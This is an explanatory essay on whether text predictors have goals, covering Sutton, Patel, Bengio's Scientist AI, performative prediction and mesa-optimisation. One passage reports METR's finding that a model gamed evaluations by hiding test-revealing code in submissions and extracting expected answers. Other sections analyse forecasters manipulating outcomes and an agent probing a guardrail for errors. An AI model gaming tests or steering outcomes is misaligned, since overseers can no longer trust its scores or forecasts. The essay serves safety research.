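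### Sutton's position in 2026

Sutton made a narrower version of the same argument in a recorded talk, *AI Creativity and Discovery* (2026), which defines discovery as generating varied possibilities, evaluating them and keeping the best. Generative AI, meaning systems trained to produce output like their examples, can generate varied possibilities because its output is partly random. But supervised pretraining gives it no way to evaluate them, so none are kept. The evaluation can come from a person, who might pick the best of ten pictures, or from an explicit objective such as checkmate or a finished proof.

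The talk differs from the interview in two ways. Sutton says that even a model of the world would not be enough for discovery, so his argument no longer depends on whether language models have one. He also lists systems that have found things both new and good, including the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, which is a language model with access to a programmer's tools. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* therefore presents the criticism as applying to ordinary generative AI, and not necessarily to language models combined with search, checking programs or RL.

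In July 2026 Sutton launched a company called Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. He and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, discussed their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put fluent language at about a fifth or a quarter of intelligence. Javed said that any amount of pretraining is fine and that they object to models that stop learning afterwards, which is a much milder position than calling pretraining the wrong place to start.

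Sutton also explains in that discussion that AI does well at Go and mathematics because people already know the rules, so the system doesn't have to find out what each move does. He says the field has no example of a system that learns a model and then plans with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the model-based RL agents that balance poles and control simulated robots do that. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that a system has discovered for itself. An example from Sutton's talk in Shanghai that month shows what they mean. Hu (2026), in the Chinese-language report *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*, quotes Sutton as saying that a proper model should be able to answer "If I take this job, will I be happy?"

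Sutton is also more hopeful about where the industry is going. In Jin's *A Conversation with Sutton, Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also in Chinese, he says he is disappointed by eight years of focus on human data, but describes the arrival of AI agents as a turn back towards learning from experience.

### How developers add direction to a predictor

If a predictor lacks only the value term, perhaps someone else can supply it. Developers and users do so in several ways, which differ in where the goal ends up.

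The simplest is a prompt. The singer tells the model about the concert and asks which treatment to take. The model is now predicting what follows a request of that kind, and B becomes a more probable recommendation because, in the training text, people giving advice suggest fast treatments to patients in a hurry. The model need not compare any expected values to get there. Its weights stay the same, and the next user can ask for the opposite. A prompt works only as well as the training text allows, and a base model may respond to a question with more questions. (Some researchers describe the result as a character with goals, which the model portrays.)

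A second method is to ask the model which actions came before a good result. Developers train it on records that include how things turned out, then give it the result they want and have it fill in the action. A family of systems called decision transformers works this way. By Bayes' rule, the model's answer is

$$p(a\mid \text{good}) \propto p(a)\,p(\text{good}\mid a),$$

where $p(a)$ is how often people took the action in the records. This favours actions that work, but it doesn't pick the best one. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 10% of patients and B to the other 90%, and a user asks what a cured patient took. The model gives A a probability of

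$$\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.6}\approx 0.14.$$

A cures more patients, but the model mostly recommends B because doctors mostly prescribed it.

Repeating the process gets around this. If developers let the model prescribe, keep only the cases that ended in a cure and retrain it on those, the odds that it prescribes A rise by half each round. The model prescribes A to 56% of patients after six rounds and to 99.7% after twenty. By then the process is very close to RL with a cure as the reward.

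Developers can also put the predictor inside another program. In the simplest case, the program runs whatever command the model writes, adds the result to the context and prompts the model for the next command. The model's tokens now affect which tokens come next, so Sutton's remark about tokens no longer applies. But the loop has no measure of which results are good, so it still needs a prompt or some other source of direction. A planning program instead lists possible actions, uses the model to predict what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes and carries out the best action. This implements the formula for $a^*$, with the model supplying $p$ and a few lines of code supplying $v$.

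A planner of this kind is vulnerable to errors in its predictions, because the option that looks best is often one whose value the model has overestimated. Suppose 1,000 options are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option the planner picks will have an estimated value of about 3.2 on average. This average overestimate grows with the number of options.

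In RL on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful outputs more probable. Because training changes the network itself, the model still tends to produce such outputs when there is no planner and the prompt doesn't mention the reward. Whether the trained model has a goal is a separate question, as is whether any such goal is the one the grader was meant to measure.

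### Patel's reply

Patel's answer to Sutton relies on the last of these methods. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel accepts that a model of what people say differs from a model of what will happen, but thinks the important question is whether the first helps a system learn the second. Patel's evidence is that developers have used RL to train models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write whole working applications, which the developers could not have done starting from a network with random weights.

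Arithmetic supports Patel's argument. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of 500 attempts will contain at least one success more than 99% of the time, so RL has something to strengthen. If a problem has only one correct answer, 50 tokens long, a network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a one in $10^{250}$ chance of producing it. In practice, that network would never receive a reward, so training would not change it.

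Patel compares human text to fossil fuel, borrowing the analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The supply will run out, but that doesn't make using it a mistake. AlphaGo started from records of human games and became better than any human player. Its successor AlphaZero learned without them and was better still. Sutton draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods relying on human knowledge keep losing in the end to methods that make better use of computing power. He concedes to Patel that researchers could in principle begin with human knowledge, but says that in practice they become attached to it. His argument is a forecast about which research programme will win, and it could be right even if pretrained models are a good starting point.

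Patel also argues that imitation is a kind of RL with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses the next token and gets a reward that depends on how well it did. The comparison is useful, but prediction loss differs from a reward for correct guesses. For the coin that comes up heads 85% of the time, the loss favours a probability of 0.85, while a reward of 1 for each correct guess would favour guessing heads every time. More importantly for Sutton, a one-token episode ends before the guess can affect anything.

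Patel agrees with Sutton about several weaknesses of current methods. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens for a pass-or-fail reward that conveys at most one bit of information. Animals learn far more from what they observe as they act. Patel expects the systems that follow language models to look more like Sutton's design, even if language models reach human-level intelligence first.

### Whose goal it has to be

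The last step of Sutton's argument relies on a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Nothing in the definition requires the goals to belong to the system doing the computation. A good accountant can work out the cheapest way to carry out a plan without caring whether it succeeds, and we don't usually consider the accountant less intelligent for that. A predictor that helps users achieve their goals likewise contributes to the computational part of that ability. On this reading, McCarthy's definition supports the claim that intelligence needs a goal somewhere, but gives no reason to think that the predictor itself must have one.

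Sutton's earlier writing also sets a looser standard for having a goal. *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence*, which Sutton published in 2020, treats having a goal as depending partly on how an observer sees the system. Someone who uses a thermostat, for example, will see it as trying to keep the room at a certain temperature. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, *The Definition of Intelligence*, Sutton followed the philosopher Daniel Dennett in proposing that a system has a goal when it is useful to think of it that way.

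By that test, whether a language model has a goal depends on what it is doing. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug tries one repair after another until the tests pass. Saying that it is trying to fix the bug predicts its next actions quite well. Attributing a goal to a base model that responds to a question about France with more geography questions is much less useful. Sutton's flat denial in 2025 that language models have goals therefore fits the base model better than the agent.

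### Theorems and research projects

Sutton made an exception for mathematics even in the 2025 interview. When Patel brought up the Olympiad results, Sutton said that mathematics is more like standard planning, where the consequences of each step follow from the rules. A system can have the goal of finding a proof, and Sutton agreed that these models are "in some way given that goal".

The exception has since become large. In October 2026, OpenAI posted work by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described the proofs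 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both companies included versions that a computer can check.

Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models were not repeating what someone had said. The results refute the idea that a system built on a text predictor can only reproduce its training data. They are compatible with Sutton's narrower claim, because a proof is either valid or not, which provides the standard for evaluation that Sutton says discovery needs.

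Sutton's view is harder to reconcile with Zvi Mowshowitz's report in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. To solve a hard problem from one prompt, a model has to notice and abandon its own bad ideas along the way. At least some of the evaluation must therefore have happened in the text it generated, without a person or a checking program stepping in. That evaluation was imperfect, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

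AI systems have done much worse at inventing new methods for training AI. The research group Epoch AI asked models to find a technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the models had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time on experiments, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's gain. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

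This result doesn't support Sutton's view that prediction without a goal is limited, because the models had a goal. Epoch AI told them what to improve, and they could measure their progress by running experiments. They lacked either good ideas or enough chances to test them. A computer can often check a proof quickly and with little computation, whereas testing a training method means training a model, and the outcome is noisy. Nobody knows the rules that determine which training methods work, so the models had to infer them from a limited number of trials. This does fit Sutton's 2026 remark that AI succeeds where people already know the rules, but it is one comparison with one human method, and a system might fail at it for many other reasons.

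Leading developers add RL after pretraining, so none of this evidence comes from a pure predictor. The theorems show what prediction and added direction can do together. They count strongly against Sutton's claim that a pretrained language model is the wrong starting point, because the developers started with one. They don't show whether a base model could have found the same proofs from a prompt alone. A fair test would give the same problems to one model before and after RL, and also to the earlier version with a proof checker filtering its attempts. Even if the earlier version did well with the checker, Sutton could fairly say that the checker had supplied the evaluation.

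GPT-5.6 Sol also shows what can go wrong when a system does have direction. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same test software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of its prompts may have affected how often this happened. But a model that plants code in one submission to do better on a later one plainly has direction, and here it was working towards a high score when METR wanted it to do the task.

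## The view that a predictor without goals is possible and safer

Sutton sees a predictor's lack of goals as a defect, but Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, sees it as the best reason to build one. A model that cheats for a high score needs the ability to cheat and a goal that cheating serves. Bengio thinks developers can keep making models more capable without giving them such a goal. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a system of this kind, called Scientist AI.

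*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. It contains mathematical and philosophical arguments but no experiments, and LawZero is still building the system. The central component is a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the network takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

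### Separating claims from facts

A language model trained on the sentence "the Earth is flat" learns to assign that sentence a higher probability. LawZero would first rewrite the sentence as a record that a particular website made the claim in a particular year. The record is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting *contextualisation*. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements stay as plain facts. Almost everything else, including most claims in scientific papers, becomes a report of who said what, where and when.

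The predictor then has to explain why each source said what it did. One explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true, but the source might also be mistaken, joking or selling something. Suppose, to invent a case, that 20% of a certain kind of drug work, and that a blog praises 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that don't. When the blog praises a new drug, the probability that it works is

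$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.6}\approx 0.27.$$

A language model trained on the blog would predict praise, because the blog usually gives it. Scientist AI should output 0.27. If ten other websites copy the blog, praise becomes more common in the data, but the output should stay at 0.27 as long as the predictor recognises the copies.

Users put their questions in the form reserved for facts, so they are asking whether a drug works rather than what someone would write about it. Contextualisation is also meant to stop the predictor from imitating the drives of the people who wrote its training text.

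### Training towards the posterior

The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*, which is what a perfect reasoner would believe after seeing the data. Such a reasoner starts with a prior, $P_0$, which spreads probability over possible causal explanations of the world and favours simpler ones. Updating on a dataset $D_n$ gives

$$P_n(y\mid x)=P_0(y\mid x, D_n),$$

the probability of statement $y$ given context $x$ and the data. The network, $Q$, tries to match $P_n$, and its loss is zero only if it matches on every question. Nobody can compute $P_n$ exactly, so developers would need indirect ways to push $Q$ towards it. One is a second network, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements such as the steps of a proof. The predictor judges how likely each statement is, and people can read them.

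Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, which means no update depends on what the system's deployed outputs cause in the world. Developers can't reward an answer for its effects, or save several versions of the network and keep whichever did best after release. They can still train the predictor to forecast the effects of an action, including the effects of its own answers. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio adds that the ban covers effects the system only anticipates. Otherwise training might favour answers that would persuade engineers to give the system more computing power, since that would reduce its future errors.

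Bengio and colleagues also define the condition formally. For any relabelling of future outcomes that leaves the past and the prior unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version in the same way. Their example is a point that starts at 0 and moves left or right at random along a line, where the announced forecasts influence which way it goes. Swapping left and right leaves the prior unchanged, so an invariant predictor must treat the two directions alike. It can't steer the point to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it to −5 as well. But it could steer the point to 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and the condition gives no protection where the future has no such symmetry.

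### Forecasting an agent without being one

Suppose a buyer asks a predictor how likely a seller is to lie about the state of a roof, and the predictor answers 0.9. Predicting that the seller will lie doesn't make the answer deceptive. It would be deceptive if the predictor estimated 0.9 but answered 0.1 so that the sale would go ahead.

Goal-directed behaviour adapts to circumstances so that it still reaches its outcome, whereas an honest forecast changes only when the evidence does. If the predictor learned that the sale would benefit its developers, its answer about the seller should stay at 0.9. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare such a predictor to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but contain no preference about whom it hits. The comparison shows that prediction without preference is possible in principle, but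 not whether training a neural network would produce it.

Fornasiere and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning the actions open to a system. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two. They don't consider an ordinary language model a substitute, because sampling text from it often produces agentic behaviour by imitation.

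### A guardrail for harmful answers

An honest answer can still help someone do harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives a probability of 55%. Before releasing this number, the system uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a harmful outcome if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. The estimate for releasing it is 30%, so the system withholds the answer.

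The comparison uses log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $H$ is the harmful event, the system withholds an answer $q$ when

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid \text{release } q)-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid \text{no answer})\;\ge\;\alpha,$$

where the designers choose the threshold $\alpha$. If the risk without an answer were 1% (LawZero doesn't give a figure), releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by 3.7. Log-odds also pick up changes in very small risks. Going from one in a million to one in a thousand is an increase of 6.9.

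The guardrail chooses according to consequences, which the predictor is not supposed to do. Bengio and colleagues accept this because people write the guardrail's rule and can inspect it, whereas a goal in a network's weights could go unnoticed.

### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor that underestimated harm in the cases that mattered could get past it. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability that training produces such a predictor.

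They first choose a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human control. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers anything. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

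- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times more common training can make dangerous predictors within a band.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at most one in a million predictors in any band is dangerous at the start, and that training makes them at most 50 times as common. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most $50\times 0.000001=0.00005$, or one in 20,000. If training could make them a million times as common, the bound would be 1, which would give developers no information.

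The bound holds because the overall probability is an average of the probabilities within the bands, weighted by how often training lands in each. Within a band, the starting fraction is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. Each band's probability, and therefore the average, is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$.

The hard part is showing that the product is small, and nobody can currently compute either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause serious harm, the predictor would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ makes all 10,000.

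Bengio and colleagues call this estimate a heuristic, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the estimate is tiny only because it treats the errors as independent. A predictor that wrongly treated growing emotional dependence as harmless might make all 10,000 errors for that one reason, and the full set of errors would then be about as likely as the misconception itself. They reply that a systematic misconception would still have to line up with the particular harm, which they expect to be rare. That is plausible when the harm requires an elaborate plot, but less so when a simple misconception is enough to cause it.

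The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards harmful consequences, it doesn't directly favour dangerous predictors. Bengio uses Go to explain how rare they are at the start: if one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, random play wins with probability $10^{-200}$. Go also shows how the argument could fail. A network trained only to predict experts' moves plays far better than chance, although its loss doesn't measure winning, because imitating experts makes winning more likely. Contextualisation should prevent this particular problem, since the predictor would report how likely an expert is to make a move rather than make one itself. But some other property that training favours might still be correlated with danger.

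Bengio and colleagues prove several things, each under conditions that they mostly argue for informally.

| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The posterior is consequence-invariant | The formal definitions, including the choice of prior |
| The safety bound | Some finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists (the bound is useful only if the product is small) |
| Unjustified confident answers become rare | Training approaches the posterior on the questions users ask |
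| The deployed system is safe in the limit of unlimited training | Training approaches the posterior, and the guardrail is adequate even with a perfect predictor |

This view makes the substantial assumption that the guardrail is adequate. Suppose the system can release any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1, and it releases 100 answers, each just under that limit. If the increases add up, the total is nearly 10, enough to raise a risk of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers would have to check this for each deployment, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

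### Forecasts that change the outcome

The main objection to a goal-free predictor is that it might score better by changing what it predicts. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly for Brazil. A predictor could influence outcomes indirectly, because people act on its answers.

Sociologists have studied this effect since 1948, when Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". His example, recounted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), was a bank run in which a false rumour that the bank is failing leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank then fails. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default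 may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

If $\mathcal D(\theta)$ is the distribution of outcomes after someone deploys a model with weights $\theta$, the model's loss in use is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The weights appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the world in which those predictions are scored. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is scored in the world it creates. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the world it creates, so that retraining on data from that world would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues show that the optimal and stable models can differ.

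Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored the same problem in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). Its characters argue about a machine that learns to predict anything by reducing its error, and the story doesn't show any of them to be right. An intern worries that several different forecasts could each come true because the machine made them, and that the machine would need some way to choose between them. A mathematician replies that training only makes the machine's outputs more like past observations, which is different from planning for a high score. An economist compares parts of the machine to traders in a prediction market, who might profit by causing events that nobody else expected.

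A small invented case makes the incentive precise. Suppose that announcing a probability $p$ makes an event happen with probability $f(p)=0.2+0.6p$. The only forecast that comes true in its own terms is 0.5, since $0.2+0.6\times0.5=0.5$. The expected log score, which is minus the expected loss, is

$$S(p)=f(p)\log p+\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)\log(1-p).$$

| Announced forecast | Actual probability of the event | Expected log score |
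|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.679 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | −0.729 |

Announcing a probability of about 0.83 gives the best score, even though the event then happens only about 70% of the time. Making the event easier to predict raises the score by about 0.083, while exaggerating its probability lowers it by about 0.055. Announcing 0.17 scores equally well by making the event less likely. A forecaster selected for its realised score would therefore make outcomes more predictable, and its forecasts would also be wrong.

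### Why a fixed dataset removes the incentive

The slope of the score separates the pressure to be accurate from the pressure to influence the event:

$$\frac{dS}{dp}=\underbrace{\frac{f(p)}{p}-\frac{1-f(p)}{1-p}}_{\text{accuracy}}\;+\;\underbrace{0.6\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}}_{\text{influence}}.$$

At a forecast of 0.6, the accuracy term is −0.17, which pushes the forecast back towards 0.5. The influence term is +0.24, so together the two terms push the forecast up.

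Suppose developers instead train the predictor on records of past events, where someone had announced a probability of 0.5 each time and half the events happened. The network's output during training can't change these records, so $f$ is fixed at 0.5 and the influence term disappears. The score becomes $0.5\log p+0.5\log(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.5. A network that outputs 0.83 would score −0.98, and training would move its output towards 0.5.

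This removes the incentive from training, but the predictor's answers will still affect the world after release. Bengio and colleagues therefore have the surrounding program, called the scaffold, query the predictor for what the probability would be *if* the system announced $q$. The correct answer here is $0.2+0.6q$, which is 0.32 for an announcement of 0.2 and 0.70 for an announcement of 0.83. The announcement equals the resulting probability only at 0.5, so the scaffold announces 0.5. Getting accurate answers to such queries is hard, because the records may contain few cases in which people announced different forecasts in otherwise similar situations. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem.

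Two forecasts about a threatened bank may both be self-consistent, one in which everyone expects it to fail and another in which everyone expects it to survive. The scaffold then has to choose between two futures. Bengio and colleagues would let it choose the safer one. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the least specific forecast. Choosing the safer future gives the whole system a goal, although a visible one.

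Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but a forecast of 20% doesn't trigger it, so the risk stays at 90%. The forecast with the best score is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the care that would save most of these patients.

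### How the incentive can return

Suppose developers train several predictors on the same records, release them all and keep the one with the best results. None of them needs to plan. If one happens to output 0.83 where the others output 0.5, it will score 0.028 better per forecast on average. This advantage is small compared with the random variation in individual outcomes, so the gap takes about 2,700 independent forecasts to reach two standard errors, but a widely used service could make that many in a day.

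Consequence-invariant training excludes this kind of selection, but customers can still produce it. If clients move to the forecasting company with the best track record, companies whose forecasts happen to influence events will tend to grow. Hudson lists economic competition as one way the incentive to influence events could return without any gradient passing through the world. A predictor might also learn to search for high-scoring answers, or apply behaviour learned from historical data in situations where it has influence.

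Engineers also have an ordinary reason to select models by their results after release. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal on the loss a decision-maker experiences after release, so it develops ways to minimise that loss directly. This is an improvement for a company that only wants accurate forecasts, but Bengio would see it as the kind of training that could teach a predictor to steer the outcomes it predicts.

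Retraining on new data is less worrying. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add the observed results of one predictor's deployment to the dataset for the next. In the invented case, when the first predictor announces 0.2, the event happens 32% of the time, so the next predictor announces 0.32. Later versions announce 0.39, 0.44 and so on towards 0.5, not 0.83. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the loss is suitably curved and small changes in the model have small enough effects on the world. But in the intensive care unit, successive predictors would keep switching between forecasts above and below the threshold. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, also warns that retraining may settle on a model far from the best one.

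A predictor that forecasts the outcomes of several possible actions also has an incentive to lie if developers score only the forecast for the action taken. Hudson gives an example in which action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. An honest predictor leads the user to choose A and gets an expected log score of −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the user chooses B, whose outcome is more predictable, so the expected score rises to −0.56 and the false forecast for A is never tested. Hudson proposes scoring two predictors against each other. Neither then gains by making the world more predictable, because that helps its rival equally. Hudson proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium when both predictors know the true probabilities, and in small experiments the method removed manipulation that a model had already learned. It could complement Bengio's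 approach when developers can't avoid training on results from deployment.

### Rewriting the text

Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it. A program that contextualised text from most of the internet would have to decide what counts as a measurement or a proof. They propose that it treat doubtful cases as reports that someone made a claim, which loses some information but avoids presenting a falsehood as a fact.

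It is harder to ensure that a question in factual form means to the predictor what users think it means. Outside mathematics and measurement, the predictor's data contain few plain facts. It might learn that "X is true" means that careful people say X, which would fit much of the data almost as well as the intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues argue that the truth of X explains more, because it accounts for measurements, contradictions and reports from many sources at once. This argument is persuasive in fields such as engineering, where errors regularly show up in practice, but weaker where the sources share a mistake that nobody has tested. Bengio said in the talk that he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning, and proposed tests to look for it.

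### Beliefs that never reach words

The network might also contain an internal optimiser with its own aim, and some researchers argue that accurate prediction tends to produce one. The network could represent knowledge that never appears in the Explainer's statements and give misleading answers about harm. Getting a model to report all the knowledge it represents is called the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved.

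They reply that such an optimiser would have to reveal itself in its explanations or give a coordinated set of wrong answers. Wrong answers raise the loss, and they expect coordinated ones to be rare at any given loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes coordination harder. But the increase in loss could be very small. If 1% of training questions concern safety and the optimiser answers one in 10,000 of those wrongly, it gets only one training question in a million wrong. The argument then depends almost entirely on rarity, and therefore on the two numbers that nobody has measured.

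### Hazards that the data do not reveal

The theorem defines danger using posterior probabilities, not what is actually true. A perfect predictor trained on everything people had written by 1935 would probably have given a low probability to the idea that the new refrigerant gases would damage the ozone layer, which scientists didn't work out until the 1970s. It would have answered questions about making the gases and still been safe by the theorem's definition.

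Bengio and colleagues accept this limit. They claim that the predictor will make the errors anyone with the same evidence would make, but won't have aims of its own. Withholding answers when the posterior is uncertain would prevent some accidents, but it can't help with a hazard to which the posterior assigns almost no probability.

### A predictor inside an agent

A goal-free predictor can still be part of a system with goals, such as a planning program that uses the predictor's forecasts to choose actions. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such systems to future work, along with deliberate misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public access and block questions about what an agent would do, such as how an expert chemist would make a particular drug.

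Bengio and colleagues regard the combination as useful too, because it answers the worry that a purely passive system couldn't compete. The scaffold could search databases, run programs or propose experiments, while the predictor estimated the risks. The predictor could also check the actions of an AI agent that its developers don't trust.

In this last use, the agent may look for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions. An agent that can try 5,000 independent variations has a better than 99% chance of getting one through, even if the predictor has no goals. Bengio acknowledged in the talk that developers would have to design agents that don't exploit the guardrail in this way. He said he had plans for this but didn't describe them.

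## The view that accurate prediction produces goal-seeking

Bengio's design works only if training a network for accuracy doesn't also produce an internal optimiser. Some researchers expect it would. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a network trained purely to predict would probably also end up steering toward outcomes, and that it would have goals other than prediction.

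Getting from accurate prediction to that conclusion takes three claims:

- A good predictor of text has to model people, and other systems, that pursue goals.
- To model them well enough, it has to run a goal-directed search of its own.
- A network that runs such searches will acquire goals about the outside world.

Bengio accepts that a predictor must model goal-seekers to forecast, for example, what a dishonest seller will say. The dispute is about whether modelling goal-seekers accurately makes the predictor seek goals itself.

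### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question. The professor thinks silently before answering, so only the answer appears in the transcript. To predict it, a network has to work out how the professor understood the question, what the professor knows and how that knowledge applies. If the question is new, memorising old answers won't help. They conclude that a network that can predict such answers must be able to reason about new physics at least as well as the professor.

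That is right for a network that does predict the answer, but a low average loss is weak evidence that a network does so. Suppose the answer is 200 tokens long and only five tokens depend on the physics. A network that understands the physics gives each of the five a probability of 0.9, and one that doesn't gives each 0.1. The first network makes the whole answer about 59,000 times more probable, but its average loss is only 0.055 lower. Training does favour learning the physics, but weakly, and a network can improve a great deal on easier tokens first.

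Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can require more ability than its writer had. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer picked 53 and 59 and multiplied them to get 3,127, but the predictor sees 3,127 first and has to factor it. Similarly, a person makes mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to know that person well enough to guess which mistake comes next. An author may also spend hours on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so it does not limit a model to human ability.

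Commenters on the essay objected that this argument describes the task, while the essay's title and last line describe the trained network. The lowest possible loss may require superhuman ability, but we can't infer from that what a real network will reach, or how. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the argument is only about what training rewards, and that training keeps rewarding improvement past human level. Read that way, the argument is sound, but it concerns ability rather than goals.

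Yudkowsky points out that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly behaving like a handaxe. He means that a predictor need not think like the people it predicts. By the same reasoning, a predictor of people with goals might not need goals either, which creates a difficulty for the next step in the argument.

### When a network benefits from searching

Hubinger and colleagues asked which kinds of training would favour a mesa-optimiser, a network that runs a search itself. They contrasted tic-tac-toe, where a few fixed rules are enough for perfect play, with chess and Go, where most positions are new and the strongest programs of 2019 searched through possible moves.

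They think variety favours search. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a completely different response. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate responses. It can spend them on tuning a response to each situation, or spend $f(x)$ of them on building a network that contributes $x$ bits by searching whenever a situation arises. Each situation then gets a total of

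$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x.$$

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the $x$ that makes this total largest. To invent some numbers, let $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$.

| Kinds of situation | Bits from tuning, per situation | Bits from internal search | Share from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 75 | 50 | 40% |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

In the toy model, tuning a response to each kind of situation works better when there are ten kinds, but putting everything into one search procedure works better when there are 200. The internet's text is extremely varied, which seems to favour search in a language model. However, the toy model assumes that no two situations share a solution, whereas the same grammar, facts and common phrases help with millions of documents.

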